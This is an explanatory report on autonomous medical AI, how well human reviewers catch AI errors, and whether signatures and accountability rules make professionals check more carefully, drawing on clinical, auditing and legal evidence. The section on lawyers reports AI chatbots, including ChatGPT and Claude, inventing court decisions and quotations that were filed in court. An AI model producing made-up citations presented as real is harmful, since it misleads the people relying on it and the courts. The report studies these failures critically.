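Eye screening has used autonomous AI for longer. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in a year, and no doctor interprets the images. Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's performance and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the AMA has asked developers of autonomous medical AI to do both.

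In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues compared the device's results with those of an independent reading centre. The centre worked from more detailed images, which could reveal disease the AI missed, so this was a much harder test than agreement with the company's doctors. The device caught 87.2 percent of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't.

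A narrow task also makes it easier to accept liability. Digital Diagnostics' AI answers one question about one kind of photograph, and the company knows roughly how often the answer is wrong. The company isn't responsible if a clinic screens the wrong patient or ignores a referral. Doctronic's AI judges about 190 drugs from what patients tell it, so its error rate is harder to measure and its insurer's risk is harder to price.

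### Bills to let AI prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025 and doesn't seem to have advanced. Like the RISE and AI LEAD Acts, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. It would not settle who is liable for the AI's prescribing errors.

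Utah may act sooner. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the state's AI office published in November 2026 for the 2027 session. The draft distinguishes AI that only assists a clinician, AI that acts under a written protocol before a clinician's review, and AI that treats patients "without meaningful review". Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient. A doctor whose name was on a prescription only because of a protocol wouldn't meet that test. The company would be held responsible as a health care provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims.

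### What takes the signature's place

Testing before release does part of what a doctor's review does, because it can show that an AI is usually right. But 250 cases is a small test. Even if the AI got all of them right, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Testing also can't show whether the renewal for the woman on metformin is one of the mistakes.

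Sampling replaces continuous supervision, and it can reveal that an AI has got worse after an update. It rarely protects the patient whose renewal was wrong, because the doctor reviews it only after the prescription has gone out. If 3 of 1,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a 10 percent sample would have about a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 5 percent sample about a 14 percent chance. But Utah requires companies in its newer pilots to report a severe injury within 24 hours and return to full human review, so one detected case could protect later patients.

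Insurance replaces the signer's ability to pay, and probably improves on it. It includes no checking, although an insurer might demand audits or charge more after a bad year. It pays only if the patient has a valid claim and the policy covers it.

A company that patients can sue has a reason to correct faults in its AI, and unlike a signing doctor, it can correct them. The company has no medical licence to lose, but Utah can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, which would stop all of the company's prescription renewals. That is a heavier penalty than suspending one doctor, and officials may hesitate to use it when many patients rely on the service.

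None of these replaces a doctor who knows the patient and might look up last week's blood test. Doctronic's log would show exactly what the AI asked and what the woman answered, perhaps more reliably than a doctor would remember it. But an investigator could read the whole log and find no mistake, because the test result was in another record that nobody was required to check.

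## How many AI errors do human reviewers catch?

Researchers can measure how many AI errors reviewers catch only if they know where the errors are, so they usually insert the errors themselves. In one such experiment, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Reviewers in other studies have done much better, although some gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors they would have caught, because nobody knew in advance which recommendations were wrong.

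### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The doctors edited each draft before sending it to a fictitious patient.

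Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last offered general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment.

Each of the four errors in the AI-drafted replies got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one doctor dealt with all four. Seven to nine doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so another four to eight edited it but left the error in. Editing a draft was therefore not proof that these doctors had reviewed it carefully. In California, these replies could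 all have been sent without an AI disclaimer as long as the doctor had read them.

Ninety percent of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, and that overworked doctors may welcome any tool that seems likely to reduce their workload.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group of doctors answering the same messages without AI. Some of the 20 might still have missed the signs of ketoacidosis or given outdated vaccine advice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians found about as many inaccuracies in summaries written by other clinicians (12) as in the AI's (11). Biro's results show that the doctors let most of the errors through, but not that patients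 would have been safer if the doctors had written the replies themselves.

Four faulty drafts in 18 may be a realistic rate. When physicians audited 100 AI-drafted messages for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), they flagged at least one error in 57 of them. They used a broad definition of error that included poor handling of clinic workflow, and nobody knows how many errors they missed.

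Clinicians may be choosier in practice than in a simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4 percent of the AI drafts they were offered. Some of the worst drafts may never have reached a patient. However, a clinician can ignore a draft because it is too long or slow to edit, so low use isn't evidence of careful checking.

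### When the AI changes a right answer to a wrong one

Unlike Biro's experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) could test whether AI led participants into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, because they did the same task twice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate beside each one. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

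The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of those moves corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues report this as a 7 percent rate of automation bias, or 38 reversals out of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so its wrong suggestions must have led to reversals more than 7 percent of the time. The AI also reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. A hospital that measured only this average improvement would conclude that the tool was working and might never notice the 38 reversals.

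*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and incorrect advice lowered the professionals' accuracy to well below their accuracy without AI.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When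 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Only half the cases had errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training didn't prevent the drop. It may have made the drop smaller, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it measured the effect of flawed advice only against unaltered advice, not against no advice.

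### Which errors people notice

The largest recent experiment used a task that needed no medical training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in the US to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's figures themselves to control the errors.

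Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typos, such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of those where the AI had apparently copied a real number from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen.

Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. This is only modestly better than the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without looking, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong.

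The pepper plan's instruction to test the brine too early is much like the errors that broke a rule. A reviewer who didn't know the chemistry wouldn't catch the mistake by reading more slowly.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition software from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. This is the most encouraging figure for human review, but these errors are probably easier to see than a language model's. When speech recognition software gets a word wrong, the sentence often stops making sense, while a language model's mistakes usually come in sentences that read well.

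The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Biro's results don't bear this out. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Four drafts are too few to settle the matter, and catching about a third of either kind is hardly reassuring. (The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at finding omissions than at finding false additions.)

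Reviewers also need to see the AI's source material. In the comparison of AI and clinician summaries, one AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. A clinician who opened the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. A reviewer could not have found the error from the summary alone. People become more likely to defer to the AI as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

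Fox and colleagues describe commercial AI scribes that recorded a physical examination when the consultation had been by telephone. The doctor who took the call would know this was false if they read that line, but a colleague who opened the record a month later would have no reason to doubt it. Even reviewers with access to the source can miss errors. Most of Beck's participants missed the errors that required them to apply the rules, although they had the table in front of them.

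### How much expertise helps

Radiologists were among the first doctors to work with this kind of software, and an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues set the tone for the debate. When a simulated AI suggested the wrong category, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3 percent. The least experienced fell to 19.8 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

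A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), used a real product and found a sharper difference between novices and experts. Nine radiologists each checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans included at least one false alarm from the AI. The radiologists had first seen five examples in which the AI was right, to build their trust in it.

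| Readers (three in each group) | Real aneurysms found without AI | Real aneurysms found with AI | AI's false alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology | 69% | 100% | 63% | 23% |
| Qualified radiologists | 97% | 97% | 60% | 47% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 94% | 97% | 63% | 63% |

The trainees gained the most from the AI and were also the most easily misled by it. It helped the neuroradiologists little but didn't make them less accurate. Each group had only three people, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have noticeably changed the results. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists.

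A hospital has the most to gain from giving AI to its junior staff, but their sign-off is the least reliable safeguard when the AI is wrong, which is a problem for any sign-off rule.

Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, though their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact count is uncertain. All four studies that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found it paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche think these participants may not have tried very hard. Three studies found the bias among experts doing realistic work, but it was much weaker.

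That can't be the full explanation, because Biro's participants were practising doctors answering the kind of message they get at work. They may still have put in less effort for a fictitious patient than for a real one. Their task was also broader than that of a neuroradiologist looking for aneurysms, who knows exactly what to look for. They had 18 messages on different subjects and had to work out each patient's problem before judging the reply.

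Professional training may help outside medicine too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target identification task, then let them change their answer after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets relied on the advice more sensibly than members of the public of similar age and education. They had some training in working with AI, but people admitted to West Point may also differ from the public in other ways.

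Experts can improve a draft without correcting any mistakes. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye specialists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The AI's drafts were generally accurate, and much of the specialists' editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Editing the text directly took more work than telling the AI what to change, but it gave precise results, while the AI's revisions introduced new errors. A doctor who has the AI make the changes therefore has to reread the answer before signing it.

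### Rare errors and little time

Most experiments set the AI's error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. In an AI scribe pilot that Medical Economics (2026) describes, 94.7 percent of notes had no serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15 percent without any edits, many of which presumably needed none. At that rate, a doctor who signed 20 notes a day would get about one with a serious error and would have to read the other 19 just as carefully to find it. Fox and colleagues report an audit of three commercial scribes in which 31.3 percent of notes had at least one confirmed failure of some kind.

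Reviewers probably do get worse as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this sort when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, but three are probably too few to form a habit.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them, if the AI makes fewer to begin with. If an AI makes mistakes in 20 of 100 notes and the doctor catches half, 10 bad notes enter the record. If a better AI makes mistakes in two of 100 and the doctor misses both, two bad notes enter the record. Patients are safer in the second case, although the doctor's sign-off didn't prevent any errors.

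Careful review also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, editing 20 notes a day would take an hour and a half, and many employers who bought the software to save time may not have allowed for that.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the pathology experts only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI's advice led them to abandon a right answer 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse. The experts' final estimates in those cases were off by about 28 percentage points under time pressure and about 19 without it. Working faster isn't always careless, though, since Kim's most experienced readers were about a quarter quicker with the AI and no less accurate.

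### Reviewers with nothing to lose

Most of these experiments don't vary whether the reviewer signs anything or could be liable for a mistake. The doctors in Biro's study couldn't harm a patient or be sued over the drafts they sent. Doctors who had to sign real replies might check them more carefully, or might be too busy to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, among other factors, but testing that requires experiments that vary who is accountable for the result.

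Beck's experiment varied two things that might affect how hard people try. One was a bonus of £0.75, which half the participants could win if they were among the most accurate 10 percent. It made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. If they were, the threat of a penalty wouldn't have helped much either, because someone who doesn't understand the rules for counting emissions will still get them wrong when more is at stake.

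The researchers also required half the participants to supply the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more errors, presumably because agreeing was less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions this result, but not that they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for everyone else. Software that lets a doctor approve a note with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it might produce a similar trade-off, and a missed drug error could matter far more than a needless correction.

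Kim's radiologists weren't liable for their readings either, but two of them said that liability would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm even if they doubted that the patient had an aneurysm. The mock-jury experiments suggest that they would have good reason to follow it up.

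## Does a named signature make documents more accurate?

Kim's radiologists could only guess how liability would change what they did. To measure the effect, a hospital could give two groups of doctors the same AI-drafted notes with the same hidden errors, require only one group to sign, and count the errors that remain in each group's notes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from students and pilots using older kinds of automation, from auditors and company executives, and from lawyers who must sign what they file in court.

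### Students and pilots who had to explain themselves

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple flight simulation in which 80 students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the aid did better overall.

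Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Having to justify something else, such as steering, didn't have the same effect. By analogy, a hospital that questions its doctors only about how quickly they finish their notes shouldn't expect the notes to become more accurate.

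Shah and Bliss (2017) found something similar in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable for their performance.

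Professionals may respond differently. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making trained pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in airline-style cockpits. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots may already feel so responsible for a safe flight that an experimenter can't add much. The same could be true of doctors, in which case a new signature rule would change little.

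Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published student experiments on accountability and automation. In both, a researcher posing as an authority figure was present, whereas a doctor signing notes at home has nobody watching. To test accountability without an authority figure in the room, Wilkins told 20 of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game. This changed how they shared resources with an automated partner, but the game didn't test whether they caught the partner's mistakes.

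Researchers don't seem to have repeated the accountability experiment with a language model. The closest recent work rewards people for being right rather than making them explain themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the suppression persisted when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

### When accountability makes people defensive

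Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on accountability between people and found that the benefits of accountability depend heavily on the conditions. Tetlock summarised these conditions in Julie Beck's article *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017). People think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, if they respect the audience but don't know its views, and if they aren't already committed to a position. Tetlock said that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

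When people know what their audience wants, many give it that. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, attended by advertising agency staff. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

People who have already committed themselves put their effort into explaining why they were right. Tetlock calls this "post-decisional bolstering". A doctor who learns of an error a month after signing a note has a motive to defend the note, and a stronger one if admitting the error could lead to a lawsuit.

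*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists other mixed results. In some experiments, accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their own view and judged probabilities better. In others, they became more easily distracted by irrelevant details or avoided risk too indiscriminately. The radiologists who said liability would make them follow up a doubtful AI alarm described something like this risk avoidance.

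A rule that requires a signature on an AI draft usually gets the timing right, since the doctor knows before opening the draft that they will have to sign it. The audience is more of a problem, because a court might examine one note in many thousands, while the doctor's manager looks at the backlog every week and the doctor knows what the manager wants. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that holding people to a procedure can turn into "bureaucratic rituals" meant to deflect criticism. One-click approval of a note that nobody has opened would be an example.

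### Auditors who had to sign their own names

Auditing offers evidence from real work, whereas laboratory experiments last about an hour and nobody's career depends on them. Auditors check accounts that a company has prepared, much as a doctor checks a note that software has written. In many countries, the partner leading the audit traditionally signed only the firm's name, but several governments have since required the partner's own name.

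Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the audit report by name for financial years starting from April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits in the first year of the rule with earlier ones. Nobody can observe the accuracy of accounts directly, so the study used indirect signs. Abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's business doesn't explain and that may indicate manipulated profits, fell significantly. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted to be paid for the extra risk.

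It is hard to isolate the effect of the British rule because other things changed at the same time, which economists call an identification problem. The first audit reports under the rule came out in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be stricter whether or not they signed personally. Carcello and Li therefore also compared British companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe, and the results were generally consistent with an improvement. That comparison works only if the crisis affected auditors in all these places in much the same way.

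The Netherlands introduced personal signatures for auditors before Britain did, so Blay, Notbohm and colleagues could use British companies as a comparison group. They found no substantial change in Dutch audit quality on several measures. Their statistical tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically, rather than missed because of too little data.

American auditors successfully opposed a proposal that partners sign audit reports in their own names. Their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), suggested the change in 2009 and argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. Accounting firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that signatures would expose them to lawsuits. Under a compromise in force since January 2017, partners still sign in the firm's name, and the firm names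 the partner in a separate form on the PCAOB's website up to 35 days later.

Two studies of this rule's first year reached different conclusions. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also found improvement on several measures when they compared companies with themselves a year earlier. They then checked whether companies unaffected by the rule had improved as much. One comparison group had already been naming its audit partners at shareholder meetings, and the other had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect.

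Companies with newly named partners did not improve significantly more than the comparison groups on eight of nine measures of quality. For those eight, Cunningham and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation, but not a modest improvement. On the ninth measure, the companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose about 4 percent more than in the first comparison group, but not significantly more than in the second. The comparison groups make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, in which any general improvement in audits in 2017 would have looked like an effect of the rule.

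Investors don't seem to have cared much at first either. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) mentions earlier research that found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared online.

Dutch partners had to sign their audit reports, and their audits didn't noticeably change. Supporters of signatures can reasonably object that the American rule was a poor test, because it put partners' names on a website rather than their signatures on the report. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and tougher inspections than partners elsewhere, so there may have been less room for improvement.

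### Executives who certify the accounts

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American public company to certify its financial reports. Under Section 302, they must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful. Executives who certify these reports are in much the same position as someone signing a long AI draft, since they can't personally check most of the figures.

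*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies and finds that the quality of financial reports seems to have risen after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that research on the cause is weak. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and required companies to disclose weaknesses in their internal controls. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules around the same time. Any of these changes, or the fear that followed Enron's collapse, could have improved the accounts. Because the certification rule applied to all public companies, researchers had no obvious group of American companies to compare them with.

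Some researchers looked at share prices instead. In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the top executives of 688 large companies to certify their figures by August 14. If investors thought certification made the figures more reliable, the shares of companies that certified should have risen. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found no price reaction, whether or not companies certified. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that shares in certifying companies rose by more than expected. Even if the second result is right, it measures what investors believed about the accounts, not whether certification made them more accurate. A company could also certify without correcting any figures, to show that its accounts were already accurate.

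India offers a slightly better comparison. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, studied 4,128 companies for two years before and two years after the Companies Act 2013 required executives to certify annual accounts. They looked for profits that companies had rounded up, since a company that earned 2.98 million rupees may be tempted to report 3 million. Rounding up became less common in the annual figures but not in the quarterly figures, which executives didn't have to certify.

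Here the companies serve as their own comparison group, so a general change in Indian business would probably have affected both sets of figures. But annual accounts also get a full audit, and the same Act tightened the rules for auditors, so stricter auditing might explain the improvement.

A more basic problem with the American evidence is that executives have had little reason to fear punishment for a careless certification. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against executives over certifications from 2020 to 2024, although it brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023. It has never brought a case based only on a negligent certification. Most of the executives it pursued ran small companies, and it usually added the certification charge to a fraud case. The evidence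 from Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore mostly about a signature requirement that regulators rarely enforce.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top seemed to make people more honest at almost no cost. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported this effect in *PNAS* and suggested that signing before filling in a form reminds people of their moral standards in time to affect their answers. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top of the insurer's form supposedly reported driving about 10 percent more miles, which would have raised their premiums.

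In 2020 the same researchers, now with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. None of its six studies, including a much larger repeat of one of the laboratory experiments, found the effect. The researchers also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had very different mileages before anyone signed, which random assignment should have prevented.

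The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data couldn't be genuine. Unlike real drivers' mileages, for example, the reported ones were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with about as many people driving 40,000 miles as 10,000. *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

So there is no good reason to expect that moving the signature box to the top of an AI-drafted note will reduce errors. The experiments compared two places to sign, so the retraction doesn't show that signatures in general are useless. They also concerned people tempted to lie about themselves, whereas a doctor who misses an AI's mistake usually isn't lying.

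### Lawyers and invented citations

American lawyers already sign many AI-written documents. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion and written pleading. By filing the document, the lawyer certifies that, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims are supported by evidence or likely to be. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks the rule, and must normally hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible.

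The first well-known AI case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because of how they behaved after the decisions were questioned. The lawyers had their professional reputations at stake, and their response looks a lot like the bolstering Tetlock describes.

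Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI, mostly false citations. The table's 2025 totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest total comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous date |
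|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 885 of these as involving people who represented themselves and 587 as involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361 by October.

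Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 cases. The median was $3,000, which a partner at a large firm might bill in a few hours, and the largest sum was just over $110,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases, and some of the others ended with only a warning. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge also imposed sanctions that ended the case.

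Judges often punish a lawyer's response to an error more than the error itself. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer found false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. The court suspended the lawyer for a year and a day but put most of the suspension on hold.

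Courts also consider whether the lawyer had a chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility.

### Two filings from 2026

In May 2026 Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, filed a motion to stop a court from questioning a former Homeland Security official about mass layoffs. He had used Anthropic's Claude to draft it because he was short of time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026), he then sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking and looked over the cited cases himself to see whether they applied. Some of the quotations didn't exist, and he told the judge that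 he "did not double check" them. He and two other partners apologised.

Greaves checked whether the cases supported the argument, which was arguably harder than checking the quotations because it takes legal judgment. Confirming a quotation only requires searching for a phrase. Signing the document didn't help him know which checks mattered most for an AI-written draft, and a lawyer used to human colleagues might not expect a made-up quotation from a real case.

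The other example comes from a federal prosecutor's office in North Carolina, where Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with nearly 30 years' experience, filed a brief with made-up quotations from court opinions and the Code of Federal Regulations. The plaintiff, a retired Air Force colonel and lawyer who was representing himself, spotted them. Renfer first said he had filed an unfinished draft by accident. According to AI Productivity's *DOJ Attorney Admits at Hearing He Used AI After Deleting Original Brief* (2026), he later told the judge that he had accidentally deleted his original brief and used AI to recreate it.

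Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers ordered the office's senior leaders to appear and explain why the court shouldn't hold the office responsible along with the signer. An office can require someone to check every citation before filing, while an overwhelmed lawyer working alone may not admit to being overwhelmed until a court hearing.

### Why the count can't show whether certification works

Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, so the count of more than 2,000 cases doesn't show whether Rule 11 has failed. Suppose American lawyers filed 2,000 AI-assisted documents in 2024 and courts caught 14 bad ones, or 0.7 percent. If they filed 200,000 in 2026 and courts caught 400, the rate would have fallen to 0.2 percent while the count rose almost thirtyfold. These totals are made up, but the real ones could easily follow the same pattern, since far more lawyers use AI now.

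Courts are also catching a larger share of false citations, because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for them and Charlotin offers software that checks references automatically. But the database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

Even a reliable error rate wouldn't show whether signatures make filings more accurate, because there are almost no unsigned filings to compare with. Rule 11 requires a signature on practically every civil filing in federal court, including those from people without lawyers. A useful study might take random samples of filings from courts that have introduced a special certificate for AI use and from similar courts that haven't, then check every citation in both. It would also need to check filings from before the certificate was introduced, in case the courts already differed.

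The database shows that a personal signature, a professional licence and the threat of public embarrassment don't reliably make lawyers check their citations. Hundreds of them have filed false citations since *Mata* made the news, although looking up a case takes a few minutes. Court filings are also unusual in having an opponent who is paid to find mistakes or, like the retired colonel Fivehouse, is highly motivated to find them. A medical note or a food safety plan normally has no such reader, so similar errors there could go unnoticed for years.

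### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

The student experiments moderately support the idea that people check automation more carefully if they expect to justify their accuracy. The support is weak for trained professionals, since the one experiment with pilots found no effect. A signature also creates less accountability than those experiments did, because the students expected questions about what they had just done, while most doctors will never have to explain most of the notes they sign.

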